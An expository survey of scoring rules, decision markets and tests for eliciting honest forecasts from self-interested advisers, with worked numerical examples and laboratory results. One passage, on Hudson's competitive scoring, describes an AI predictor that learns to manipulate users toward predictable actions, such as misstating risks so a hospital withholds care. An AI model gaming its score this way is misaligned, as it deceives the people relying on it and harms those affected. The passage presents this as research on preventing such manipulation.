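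The managers' formula can use only the reports and the present system's results. The two consultants agree about those results, so they must also agree about how much each report would earn on average. If reporting either 60 per cent or 10 per cent earns more than the other, both consultants will want to report the figure that earns more. If the two earn the same, neither consultant has a reason to prefer the truth. Therefore, no formula can make each of them strictly prefer their own honest figure.

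The managers might settle for having the better option chosen. But many familiar scoring rules don't ensure even this, because they treat good and bad outcomes alike and pay most for forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm in which option A has a 50 per cent chance of a good result and option B has a 25 per cent chance. The adviser earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. The figures below use base-10 logarithms and add 1 to every score, which doesn't affect any comparison.

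- If the adviser is honest, the chooser takes A, and the expected score is 1 + log 0.5 ≈ 0.70.
- If the adviser claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the chooser takes B. The expected score is 1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The adviser steers the chooser to the worse option because its failure is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no payment rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the chooser always takes the option with the best forecast.

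### Choosing at random and paying more

The repair that Chen and colleagues propose is to give every option some chance of selection. After seeing the forecasts, the chooser assigns a probability to each option and lets a random draw decide. If the draw picks an option that had probability φ, the adviser's score for that option is divided by φ. An option's forecast then counts with probability φ but at 1/φ times the normal rate, so its expected score is

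φ × (1/φ) × score = score.

The adviser can expect to earn as much as if the chooser could try every option and score every forecast.

Chen and colleagues compare the chooser to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. Students who know which questions are likely to be marked will neglect the rest. They have a reason to work on every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones are worth proportionally more.

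In the energy example, suppose the company gives the option with the better forecast a 95 per cent chance of being built and the other 5 per cent. Scores for the less likely option then need to be 20 times as large. Correcting the solar forecast earns the expert 2/9 on average, whichever option is the favourite. The false claim about wind makes wind the less likely option, but the company still builds it 5 per cent of the time. When it does, the expert loses 25.6 if wind makes a profit and gains only 6.4 if it doesn't. Across all cases, the claim now loses the expert 0.32 on average, so lying earns 0.22 − 0.32 = −0.10, while honesty earns 0.22.

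The payments grow quickly as the chance of selection falls. This table shows what an honest expert would gain or lose on the solar correction if the company chose solar.

| Chance that the company chooses solar | Multiplier | Gain or loss on the solar correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.33 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.33 |
| 1% | 100 | 66.67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 666.67 |

The expected payment is 2/9 in every row, and the model's risk-neutral experts care only about the expected payment. A real consultant might refuse a contract that could cost them hundreds of times the expected fee.

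The chooser also has to sometimes try options that look worse. A chooser who thinks the alternative has a 0.4 probability of being sound expects to lose 0.2 by trying it, so a 5 per cent chance of a trial means an expected loss of only 0.01. If trying an unsound alternative would lose 100 instead of 1, the same 5 per cent chance would mean an expected loss of about 3. Cutting the chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce that loss to about 0.06, but the scores would then have to be 1,000 times as large as they would be if the trial were certain.

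Advisers don't need to know the probabilities in advance, but they must believe that every option has a real chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues concede that this may not be credible. Once the managers have heard that a system will probably fail, the only benefit of installing it is to check the forecast, so they may quietly ignore the random draw. Hudson adds that people often don't know the exact probabilities with which they choose. So an ordinary chooser who sometimes disbelieves a warning also runs trials, but has no known φ to divide by.

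In a market, even this arrangement guarantees honesty only from forecasters who consider one forecast at a time. Someone who can forecast twice may mislead the others with the first forecast and earn money by correcting them with the second.

### Buying and selling forecasts

Traders may find it easier to buy and sell contracts than to report probabilities. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) design a decision market in which a contract pays 1/φ dollars if the chooser takes a particular option and a particular outcome follows, and nothing otherwise.

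Suppose again that solar has a 5 per cent chance of selection. A contract on "solar makes a loss" pays $20 if the company builds solar and loses money. At the market's forecast, the contract costs about 33 cents. The expert thinks the chance of a payout is 0.05 × 2/3, or one in thirty, so the contract is worth about 67 cents on average. The expert should buy it, but should expect to lose the 33 cents 29 times out of 30.

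In Hanson's version, traders get their money back whenever the company chooses wind. Here they don't, which limits a trader's loss to the purchase price. The market's organiser still has to pay $20 for each winning contract. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) suggests passing this risk to a third party through insurance.

### Paying the adviser a share of the result

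A chooser who will not choose at random can still get honest advice by asking only for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues suggest offering a single expert a percentage of the profit and asking which option to take. The expert then wants the option with the highest expected profit, and the chooser can always follow the recommendation.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much more the chooser can learn this way. A payment scheme can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about which option is best and about the expected value of that option's results, but not about any other feature of those results. Any reward for predicting other features correctly would favour options with predictable results. For example, the best option might lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad option leads to one poor outcome for certain. An honest forecast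 would receive a quadratic score of 0.1 for the best option and 1 for the bad one.

They show that every scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the chooser's result. If the price rises with each purchase, the adviser keeps buying until the next share costs more than the adviser thinks it is worth, so the number of shares bought reveals the adviser's estimate of their expected value.

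In the numerical example, suppose a share pays 1 plus the chooser's result. It then pays 2 if the chooser tries a sound alternative, 0 if the chooser tries an unsound one, and 1 if the chooser keeps the tested option. Suppose also that the price starts at 0 and always equals the number of shares (including fractions) that the adviser has already bought, so that *q* shares cost *q*²/2. An adviser who thinks the alternative is sound with probability 0.6 values a share at 1.2 if the chooser tries it.

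- If the adviser recommends the alternative, they buy 1.2 shares for 0.72. These are worth 1.44 on average, so the expected profit is 0.72.
- If they recommend the tested option, they buy 1 share for 0.50. It is worth 1, so the profit is 0.50.

The adviser recommends the alternative, and the purchase of 1.2 shares tells the chooser that its expected value is 0.2.

The chooser learns much less from a warning. An adviser who gives the alternative a 0.45 probability of being sound and one who gives it 0.01 will both recommend the tested option and buy one share. The chooser learns only that each thinks the alternative is worse. If an adviser is mistaken about the alternative, no result will show the mistake.

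An adviser who knows nothing about the alternative can also recommend the tested option every time and collect 0.50. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that strictly proper schemes generally reward even experts whose information turns out to be useless. They suggest paying according to how much the chooser would have valued the information beforehand, which at least gives experts a reason to look for useful information.

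When there are several advisers, none of them can be allowed to hold a position that pays when the chooser does badly, because an adviser with such a position would want the chooser to take a bad option. This rules out an equivalent of short selling, in which stock traders sell borrowed shares to profit from a falling price.

The chooser also has to measure the result well enough to pay a share of it. This is easy for profits, but Hudson points out that people often can't specify everything they care about. The outcome may also change what they want or prevent them from reporting it.

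### Forecasting a signal instead of the result

The payment doesn't have to depend on the chosen option's result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes paying forecasters to predict a *proxy*, a separate piece of evidence that the chooser will see no matter which option is chosen. For example, the managers could run a small bench test of the rival's system, keep the result secret, and ask consultants to forecast it. The managers can score the forecasts even if they never install the system, so a consultant gains nothing by influencing the decision.

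In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the option would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. A consultant who gives the rival's system a probability *p* of success should therefore forecast a favourable test with probability

(2/3)*p* + (1/3)(1 − *p*) = 1/3 + *p*/3.

If *p* is 0.6, the honest forecast is 0.53. Managers who know how reliable the test is can work backwards from 0.53 to 0.6.

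The noise in the test weakens the incentive to be accurate. Misstating *p* by 0.3 changes the forecast of the test result by only 0.1. Under the quadratic score, this costs the consultant 0.02 on average, compared with 0.18 if the managers could score *p* against the actual result. The managers would have to pay nine times as much to restore the original incentive.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe three ways to obtain the proxy, each with its own requirements.

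- A chooser who has a signal of their own can use that. The forecasters have to trust the chooser to report it truthfully when paying them.
- A chooser without a signal can give one adviser a share of the profit in return for theirs. This adviser must not take part in the forecasting or collude with those who do.
- The chooser can ask two people for their signals and reward them for agreeing. They could agree by always giving the same answer, so the chooser needs their answers on earlier, similar questions to detect and penalise this. Again, nobody may collude.

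The simulations tested the version where the chooser has a signal. Self-interested learning programs performed nearly as well as a statistical model with access to all the information. The programs faced the same kind of decision many times, so the chooser could learn from results how signals related to success.

Managers who are considering an untested system have no such history. They can check the forecasts against the bench test, but they can't tell whether the bench test predicts performance under a full load. If the test has a flaw that makes bad systems look good, the managers will be paying consultants to anticipate the flaw. The method also assumes that the consultants' signals are independent of one another given the true state of the option, which isn't the case if they have all read the same brochure.

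### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson's method makes advisers compete. The motivating case is an AI system that people use only to make predictions, hoping this is safer than letting it pursue goals. If developers train the system to predict accurately, it may learn to influence people towards actions with predictable results.

In one of Hudson's examples, a hospital must decide whether to give a patient extra care. The patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without it and a 20 per cent chance with it. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast of 90 per cent earns 0.82 on average and an honest forecast of 20 per cent earns 0.68. A system that only maximizes its score will claim that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The hospital then withholds the care, and the system's forecast of the risk without it is accurate.

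Hudson's fix is to pay each adviser their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. Steering the chooser towards a predictable option makes the other advisers' forecasts more accurate too, so an adviser gains nothing by doing it.

Suppose two advisers forecast option A, which has a 50 per cent chance of a good result, and option B, which has a 25 per cent chance. The chooser takes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the better option. If both advisers are honest, the chooser takes A and each adviser earns 0. If one claims that A has only a 20 per cent chance, the chooser relies on the other's forecast and still takes A. The liar expects a score of 0.60 against the honest adviser's 0.70, and so loses about 0.10. If both make the false claim, the chooser takes B and each earns 0, but this isn't stable because either adviser could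 gain 0.10 by switching to the honest forecast.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the chooser takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that create this kind of competition achieve both.

Forecasts for the rejected option are less reliable. In the example, each adviser could give B any chance between about 8 and 50 per cent without losing anything. If one adviser went below 8 per cent, the other could profit by exaggerating B's chance enough to make the chooser take it, because the low forecast would then turn out to be even worse than the exaggerated one. Competition rules out the most extreme false warnings about B, but the chooser still can't tell whether its chance is 10 or 40 per cent.

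The chooser can learn more by choosing partly at random. Chen and colleagues' method requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, but with competing advisers the chooser can exclude options that look disastrous and still get honest forecasts for the rest. Hudson also considers a chooser who always takes an option on which the advisers disagree. Advisers would then have to be honest about every option, but a tiny error by one of them could make the chooser take a terrible one.

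These proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Two advisers who share a mistaken belief about an untested alternative will agree, and neither can gain by correcting it. Hudson suggests further work on advisers who have different information.

Hudson also tested the method on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way became better at predicting the results of the action that the simulated user took, but worse at predicting the results of actions in general. The user's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both the forecasts and the user's results kept improving. Competitive scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. In the main experiment, the simulated user chose at random but favored actions that looked better, so every forecast had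 some chance of being checked. Hudson reports no major change when the user considered only actions of above-median value. The experiment remains a toy setting with no real-world data.

### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

The warehouse supplier gains from a renewed contract, so a payment for accuracy competes with that gain. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a forecaster about the chance of rain before booking a venue for a ceremony. The mayor will use the park if rain is unlikely and rent a banquet hall otherwise. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

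Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent, and the forecaster thinks it is 40 per cent. Under the quadratic score, reporting slightly more than 50 per cent lowers the forecaster's score by about 0.02 on average, so a kickback worth 0.10 would leave the forecaster better off lying.

Boutilier's solution is a *compensation rule*, which pays a proper score and deducts whatever the adviser gains from the decision. Here the mayor would deduct 0.10 after renting the hall. The forecaster would then benefit equally from either venue, so only the score would matter to them. The mayor has to promise to make the right deduction after the decision, but doesn't need to reveal in advance how the forecast will affect it.

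This requires the mayor to know the size of the kickback, and a mayor who has never heard of a kickback will deduct nothing for it. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows each of the adviser's possible gains to within a range of width δ, the adviser can never gain more than 2δ by lying. That limit falls to δ if the mayor estimates every gain in the same way, such as by taking the middle of each range. Lies that change the decision will mostly occur when the mayor is almost indifferent between the venues, so they do limited harm.

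The adviser must also be willing to take part. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway would rather say nothing and keep the kickback. To prevent this, the mayor could pay the forecaster 0.10 after choosing the park, instead of deducting 0.10 after choosing the hall. In the numerical example, the adviser gains 2 when the chooser keeps the tested option, so the chooser would have to pay 2 for each alternative tried. A sound alternative is worth only 1, so the advice costs more than it can bring in if both figures are in the same currency. Boutilier recommends asking experts with small stakes or interests close to the chooser's, unless the chooser can require a forecast, as an employer might.

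The mayor's choice of venue doesn't affect whether it rains, so the mayor can always score the forecast. The managers can't score a forecast about a system they never install. To get an honest forecast from the supplier, they would need both a deduction for the contract and some chance of trying the system even when the supplier advises against it.

A chooser who doesn't know what the contract is worth to the supplier could try to outweigh it with larger scores. Suppose the adviser in the numerical example knows that the alternative is sound, and the chooser gives the less favoured option a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. A false warning raises the chance of keeping the tested option from 5 to 95 per cent, which is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the adviser. The smallest lie that works is to put the probability of soundness just below one half. This lowers the adviser's expected score by 0.5,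 so the chooser would have to multiply all scores by about four to outweigh the gain. Scores for an option with a 5 per cent chance are already multiplied by 20, so a confident warning would earn the adviser 80 if a trial proved it right and lose them 80 if a trial proved it wrong.

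## Judging a decision-maker against a critic whose advice was not taken

A chooser who wants to pay for honest forecasts must agree on the payment before the decision. Voters usually have no such agreement when a government says that the opposition's plan would have been worse, but at the next election they still have to decide which side understood the situation better.

Babichenko asks whether the public could work this out from a long record of decisions. In his model, a *decision-maker* and a *critic* face a series of choices. (He calls the critic the adviser, but the critic may know less than the decision-maker.) Each time, the decision-maker picks an option and the critic recommends one. The public sees the choice, the recommendation and the result of the chosen option. One of the two knows everything the other knows, plus something more that would allow better choices on average, and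 the public wants to find out which one.

### Why honest behaviour leaves the question open

Suppose both sides name the option they think is best. In one of Babichenko's examples, a safe option is worth 2, and a risky one is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. (Each value is 2 higher than in the numerical example.) The risky option is better if its chance of success is above one half.

Two hypothetical countries each face three equally common situations. In country A the critic is better informed, and in country B the decision-maker is. The table shows each side's estimate of the risky option's chance of success. The better-informed side's estimate is always correct.

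| Country A: decision-maker / critic | Country B: decision-maker / critic | What the public sees in both countries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 0% | 40% / 40% | Both sides choose the safe option |
| 40% / 80% | 40% / 60% | The decision-maker picks the safe option and the critic recommends the risky one |
| 80% / 80% | 80% / 60% | Both sides choose the risky option, which succeeds 80% of the time |

When the two sides disagree, the critic's advice would have been worth 2.6 on average in country A and 1.8 in country B, compared with 2 from the safe option. But the two countries produce the same record, however long the public watches, so the public can't tell whether it should have listened to the critic.

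### A test that works when both sides commit at once

Babichenko then assumes that both sides care only about winning the public's verdict. This gives them a reason to choose dishonestly, but it also makes it possible to tell them apart, as long as each side commits before seeing the other's choice.

When there are two options, the test works as follows. If the decision-maker picks the option that the critic recommended, the decision-maker gains points equal to the result. If they differ, the decision-maker loses that many points. All results are positive numbers. If the average score over the long run is zero or more, the public concludes that the decision-maker is better informed, and otherwise it chooses the critic. (With *n* options, a mismatch costs only 1/(*n* − 1) of the result, because matching is harder.)

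The decision-maker therefore tries to match the critic, and the critic tries to avoid a match. Suppose both know that the options are worth *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> on average, and the decision-maker picks the first with probability *x*. If the critic recommends the first option, the expected score is

*xe*<sub>1</sub> − (1 − *x*)*e*<sub>2</sub>.

If the critic recommends the second option, the score is the same number with the opposite sign. The critic can therefore push the score below zero unless *xe*<sub>1</sub> = (1 − *x*)*e*<sub>2</sub>. To prevent this, the decision-maker has to pick the better option less often, because more points are at stake when they pick it.

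A decision-maker must know what the options are worth to get this balance right. Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and each is equally likely to be the good one. If only the critic knows which is which, the critic can always recommend the bad one. A decision-maker who picks each option half the time loses 9 points in half of the decisions and gains 1 in the rest, an average of −4. No other mix does better, so the critic comes out ahead.

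If only the decision-maker knows which option is good, they can ignore this knowledge and pick each option half the time. Whatever the critic recommends, the gains and losses cancel out on average, so the score is zero. The decision-maker wins because ties go to them.

Babichenko proves that this test identifies the better-informed side for any number of options, even if the options change over time. To allow for bad luck, he lets the decision-maker's total over *T* decisions fall as low as −*T*<sup>3/4</sup>. The record may therefore have to be very long. If a better-informed critic can lower the score by only 0.1 per decision, the expected total takes 10,000 decisions to reach this limit. A limit of −*T*<sup>0.6</sup> would reduce that to about 316, which is still more important decisions than most governments make in one term, and a better-informed decision-maker would fail more often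 through bad luck.

### What the test does to the decisions

The public also wants good decisions, but this test gives the decision-maker a reason to make bad ones. In another of Babichenko's examples, everyone knows that one option is worth *K* and the other 1. With *K* = 9, the decision-maker's scores are as follows.

| | Critic recommends the better option | Critic recommends the worse option |
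|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker picks the better option | +9 | −9 |
| Decision-maker picks the worse option | −1 | +1 |

The decision-maker has to pick the better option with a probability *x* for which 9*x* = 1 − *x*, so *x* = 0.1. They pick the worse option 90 per cent of the time, and the public gets

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

on average instead of 9. The critic recommends each option half the time, so the critic's advice is no guide either. Neither side is confused about which option is better. If the better option were worth 99, the decision-maker would pick it only once in a hundred times, and the public would get 1.98 instead of 99.

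A different way of awarding points might do less damage, but Babichenko proves that the improvement is limited. He defines a *scoring test* as one that gives a fixed number of points to each combination of choice, recommendation and result, and compares the average with zero. With two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half of the welfare that the decision-maker could achieve, a level the decision-maker could reach by tossing a coin.

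The proof uses a safe option worth, say, 100 and a risky one worth 1,000,000 with a small probability *p* and 1 otherwise.

- If *p* is 0, the decision-maker should pick the safe option.
- If *p* is 1 per cent, the risky option is worth about 10,000 on average, so the decision-maker should pick that.

A good test would therefore have to make the decision-maker switch from almost always choosing the safe option to almost always choosing the risky one as *p* rises from 0 to 1 per cent. But the expected score from a risky choice is an average of the scores for its good and bad results, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes linearly with *p*. In any scoring test that identifies the better-informed side and avoids even worse decisions, the probability that the decision-maker picks the safe option must also be linear in *p*. This probability can't be negative, so it can fall by at most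 a hundredth of its starting value as *p* rises from 0 to 1 per cent. If the decision-maker picks the risky option at least half the time when *p* is 1 per cent, they must also pick it almost half the time when *p* is 0 and the option is certain to turn out badly.

Babichenko avoids this limit by having the public apply the scoring test only to decisions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 100 of the first 10,000. For the rest, the public promises a small chance that good results will influence the final verdict. The decision-maker then has a reason to choose well almost all the time, and the public can still identify the better-informed side with a probability as close to 1 as it likes. But voters would have to announce which decisions were tests and accept poor choices on those, which is hard to imagine if one of them was about going to war.

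### Why it matters who speaks first

In politics, the government usually announces a decision and the opposition then responds. Babichenko considers this order more natural than simultaneous choices. He proves that when one side sees the other's choice before making its own, no scoring test can in general identify the better-informed side, whichever side moves first.

There is an exception if one option is safe, the other is risky, and the critic speaks first. Let *c* be the value of the safe option and *u* the result of the risky one. The decision-maker scores 0 for picking the safe option. For picking the risky one, the score is

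- *u* − *c* if the critic recommended the safe option
- *c* − *u* if the critic recommended the risky option.

This is the amount the public would have lost by following the critic's advice instead of doing the opposite. The decision-maker wins if the average is above zero, and the critic wins otherwise.

A better-informed critic can win by giving the best advice every time. The decision-maker then can't expect to gain points by picking the risky option, and always picking the safe one leads to a tie, which the critic wins. A better-informed decision-maker can win by picking the risky option whenever they know the critic's advice is wrong. Using the values from the first example, suppose the critic recommends the safe option but the decision-maker knows the risky one has an 80 per cent chance of success. Picking the risky option earns the decision-maker 2.6 − 2 = 0.6 points on average, and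 the public benefits too.

The public does worse when the critic recommends the risky option. If the decision-maker knows it has only a 20 per cent chance of success, he or she gains 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 points by picking it and showing that the critic was wrong, but the public loses 0.6. If the critic is right to recommend it, the decision-maker does better to pick the safe option, because a success would count in the critic's favour. So this test can also identify the better-informed side, but it leads to some bad decisions.

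If the decision-maker moves first, even this test fails, however the points are set. When the decision-maker picks the safe option, the public learns nothing about the risky one, so the score can depend only on what the critic says next. If some remark made the safe choice count against the decision-maker, a critic who knew nothing could make it. If no remark did, a decision-maker who knew nothing could always pick the safe option and never score below zero. Babichenko shows that ties would have to go to whichever side moved first, so this decision-maker would win.

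Likewise, if a colleague tells the warehouse managers after a renewal that the rival's system would have been better, the managers can't tell whether the colleague knows this or is guessing.

Allowing tests other than scoring tests doesn't solve this problem if the public also wants the best decisions. Babichenko assumes that the risky option is equally likely to succeed or fail, and that the decision-maker has information about it that is right 75 per cent of the time. The decision-maker picks the risky option when the information is favourable and the safe one otherwise. Babichenko then compares two critics.

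- An informed critic has the decision-maker's information, and also learns for certain whether the risky option would have succeeded each time the decision-maker rejects it. It would have succeeded a quarter of the time, and the critic can object in exactly those cases.
- An ignorant critic can object to a quarter of the safe choices at random. These objections would be right only one time in four.

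Nobody sees the results of the options the decision-maker rejected, so an informed critic and an ignorant one build up the same kind of record. This holds for any strategy the informed critic might use, because the ignorant critic can invent the missing information and then behave the same way.

### Forecasts and changes of government

The public could learn more by asking both sides to forecast the result of the option the decision-maker picks. Babichenko suggests choosing the side whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. In country B, when the decision-maker picks the risky option, the decision-maker forecasts 2.6 and the critic forecasts 2.2. The decision-maker's average squared error is 0.64 and the critic's is 0.80, so the decision-maker wins.

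The rule for ties matters in Country A, where both sides give the same forecast whenever the decision-maker picks the risky option, and both know what the safe one is worth. The critic's extra knowledge concerns only a risky option that the decision-maker rejects. The critic can therefore only tie, and the public will make the right choice only if ties go to the critic. Babichenko observes that shrewd politicians often prefer to talk about consequences that nobody will see.

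Another possibility is to let each side govern in turn and compare the results, which gives both a reason to make good decisions. But one may govern during a recession and the other during a boom. Babichenko raises a similar objection to comparing a government with other countries or with its own country's past, since people can dispute which cases are alike.

Babichenko's positive results also depend on both sides caring only about the verdict. A government that also cared about the country would not choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 9 nine times out of ten. But if both sides chose what they thought was best, the public would again face the two identical records. The model also assumes that one side knows everything the other knows. In practice, a government may have better intelligence reports while the opposition understands the economy better, so neither knows everything the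 other does. He leaves open how well other kinds of test could do when the decision-maker doesn't have to make the best choice every time.

### Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a test?

Even if the public sees every outcome, it may not be able to tell whether a single forecaster knows anything. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considers tests that compare a series of forecasts with what happened and don't reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. He shows that someone with no knowledge can pass any such test, whatever happens.

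*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) illustrates this with a simple test that compares the average forecast chance of rain with how often it rained. A forecaster can add up all the forecasts so far and subtract the number of rainy days. They then forecast a 50 per cent chance of rain if the difference is zero, 100 per cent if it is negative, and 0 per cent if it is positive.

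If it rains on the first day, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the next forecast is 100 per cent. If the second day is dry, the total rises to +0.5 and the next forecast is 0 per cent. The total is always −0.5 or +0.5, so after 100 days the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by only half a percentage point. The forecaster achieves this without learning anything about the weather, and makes forecasts with unjustified certainty on 99 of the days.

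A tester could catch this by looking separately at the days when the forecast was 100 per cent. But Olszewski and Sandroni prove that the problem is much more general. Suppose a test uses only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way, and gives a forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least a 95 per cent chance of passing. An ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can then randomise their forecasts to have almost the same chance of passing, whatever the outcomes.

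They treat the test as a game in which nature chooses the outcomes and the forecaster chooses a forecasting method. A forecaster who knew the probabilities nature used could report them and would usually pass. The minimax theorem then implies that some way of choosing methods at random does almost as well against every possible sequence of outcomes.

Requiring claims to be falsifiable doesn't remove the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Falsifiability* (2011) gives the example of an urn containing balls of up to *n* colours. An expert is paid for naming a colour they say is impossible, and pays a penalty if somebody then draws a ball of that colour. Suppose *n* is ten, the payment is 1 and the penalty is 8.

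- An expert who has seen inside the urn can name the rarest colour. The chance of drawing it is at most 10 per cent, so the expert expects to gain at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- An expert who has seen nothing can name a colour at random. Whatever ball comes out, there is a 10 per cent chance that they named its colour, so this expert also expects to gain 0.2.

Any combination of payment and penalty that would always attract the first expert will also attract the second. This also holds for experts who propose whole theories, even if the tester can collect unlimited data.

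One way around these results is for the tester to ask for a complete theory at the start, including what the expert would predict after events that haven't happened yet. For example, the warehouse managers could ask the supplier what failure rate it would predict for the rival's system after six months without a fault. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that ignorant experts can't reliably pass and that rarely rejects a true theory. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester has some prior beliefs about the true process and accepts a small chance, given those beliefs, of failing a real expert.

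*Claim Validation* (2014) offers another way to deal with advisers who keep repeating a warning. It finds that experts who can doubt every general claim can avoid rejection, but a tester can catch them if they have to accept claims that have enough evidence behind them. A supplier that can always ask for one more trial of the rival's system is hard to prove wrong, so the managers could ask it to agree beforehand how many successful trials would be enough.

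### Why comparing two forecasters is easier

Testing an expert is easier when there is a second expert to compare. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one to any desired precision within a fixed time. The test doesn't need any predictions about events that never occur.

The test compares the probabilities that the two experts assigned to the outcomes that occurred. Suppose an event occurs 80 per cent of the time, and one expert always forecasts 80 per cent while the other always forecasts 60 per cent. Each time the event occurs, the ratio of the first expert's probability to the second's is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. Each time it doesn't, the ratio is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Multiplying these ratios gives only 2.5 in the first expert's favour after ten forecasts with eight occurrences,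 but about 9,400 after 100 forecasts with 80 occurrences.

An ignorant expert can't cheat this test as easily, because their forecasts are judged against the other expert's, which reflect the true probabilities. Whatever the ignorant expert forecasts, the combined factor in their favour averages at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

The test can favour the wrong expert if the two hardly differ. Suppose they disagree only on the first day, when one says an event is certain and the other correctly gives it a 90 per cent chance. The event will probably happen, and the record will from then on favour the overconfident expert by a factor of 1.11. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) uses a similar example to show that a test which always prefers the higher likelihood can make mistakes. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, propose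 a closely related test and show that it will detect the informed expert within a fixed time if the experts' forecasts differ enough.

As with payments for accuracy, the forecasts must differ about something the tester will see. If two consultants disagree only about a system the managers never install, the combined factor stays at 1 no matter how many years the managers wait.

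## What laboratory experiments show

The models so far assume that advisers lie whenever lying benefits them and that choosers discount what they hear by the right amount. Experimenters can test both assumptions because in a laboratory they know the truth about every option, including the ones nobody picks.

### Lying when nobody can check

In the simplest experiments, which have no chooser, a participant sees a number in private, reports any number they like, and is paid more for reporting a higher one. If people cared only about money, they would all report the highest number. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled data from many such experiments in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* and found that people lie much less than that.

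Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) compared reports that the experimenter could check afterwards with reports that nobody could check. When nobody could check, more people told partial lies, claiming a better number than they had seen but not the best one. A partial lie earns some of the extra money and still looks honest. An adviser who also wants to look honest might report a 5 per cent risk as 15 per cent instead of predicting certain failure, and small exaggerations are the hardest to detect later.

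These participants took money from an experimenter, though, and did not have to persuade anyone. Advisers usually speak to someone who acts on their advice and may already expect them to lie.

### When advisers can say only what they can prove

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, ran an experiment with 384 New York University undergraduates, half of them advisers and half choosers. They played 25 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The chooser earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the adviser earned $2 whenever the guess was red. If red stands for an unsound alternative, this adviser is in much the same position as the warehouse supplier. Both gain when a warning is believed, whether or not it is true, and both advise someone who starts out thinking the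 alternative is probably sound.

In some sessions the adviser could send any message, while in others the adviser could only state the true colour or decline to name one. Each adviser announced a plan for what to say about each colour. To vary how binding the plan was, the experimenters had the computer follow it with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent. Otherwise the adviser saw the ball and could secretly change the message.

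The table shows how much the messages revealed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational chooser would have made. A correlation of 1 means the messages revealed everything, and 0 means they were no help.

| | Plan binding 20% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message allowed, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any message allowed, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
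| Only truth or silence, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Only truth or silence, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

A plan that binds only 20 per cent of the time is close to ordinary talk. Unrestricted messages were then as useless to a rational chooser as the theory predicts, though they carried some information. A rational chooser who knew how the advisers behaved would, on average, have put the chance of red at 41 per cent when the ball was red and 30 per cent when it was blue. Some advisers were honest, but too few to change a rational chooser's guess.

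When plans were binding 80 per cent of the time and any message was allowed, the advisers' announced plans scored 0.43, but the messages they switched to after seeing the ball scored 0.02. They had promised some honesty and dropped it once they could do so unseen. When advisers could only tell the truth or stay silent, the score rose from 0.83 for the announced plans to 0.99 for the revised messages, because advisers who had drawn a red ball wanted to prove it.

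An adviser with a fully binding plan can use the same strategy as the supplier described earlier, whose severe test failed many sound systems. The best plan is to say "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. In theory, banning false statements changes nothing, because the adviser can stay silent whenever they would have said "red". In the laboratory, the ban more than doubled the score, from 0.34 to 0.77. The correlation based on participants' actual guesses also rose, from 0.22 to 0.68. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to advisers who planned as if nothing would bind them, lying when false statements were allowed and disclosing information when they were banned.

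A rule that limits advisers to provable statements may therefore help choosers more than the theory suggests. But the advisers in these experiments always had proof, and every chooser knew it, which is seldom the case with an untested alternative.

Choosers also make mistakes. Fréchette and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people trusted unverifiable claims too much. They also cite work by Jin and colleagues in which people were not suspicious enough of advisers who could have shown evidence but didn't. Both mistakes help an adviser who has no evidence for a warning.

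### Checking half of a claim

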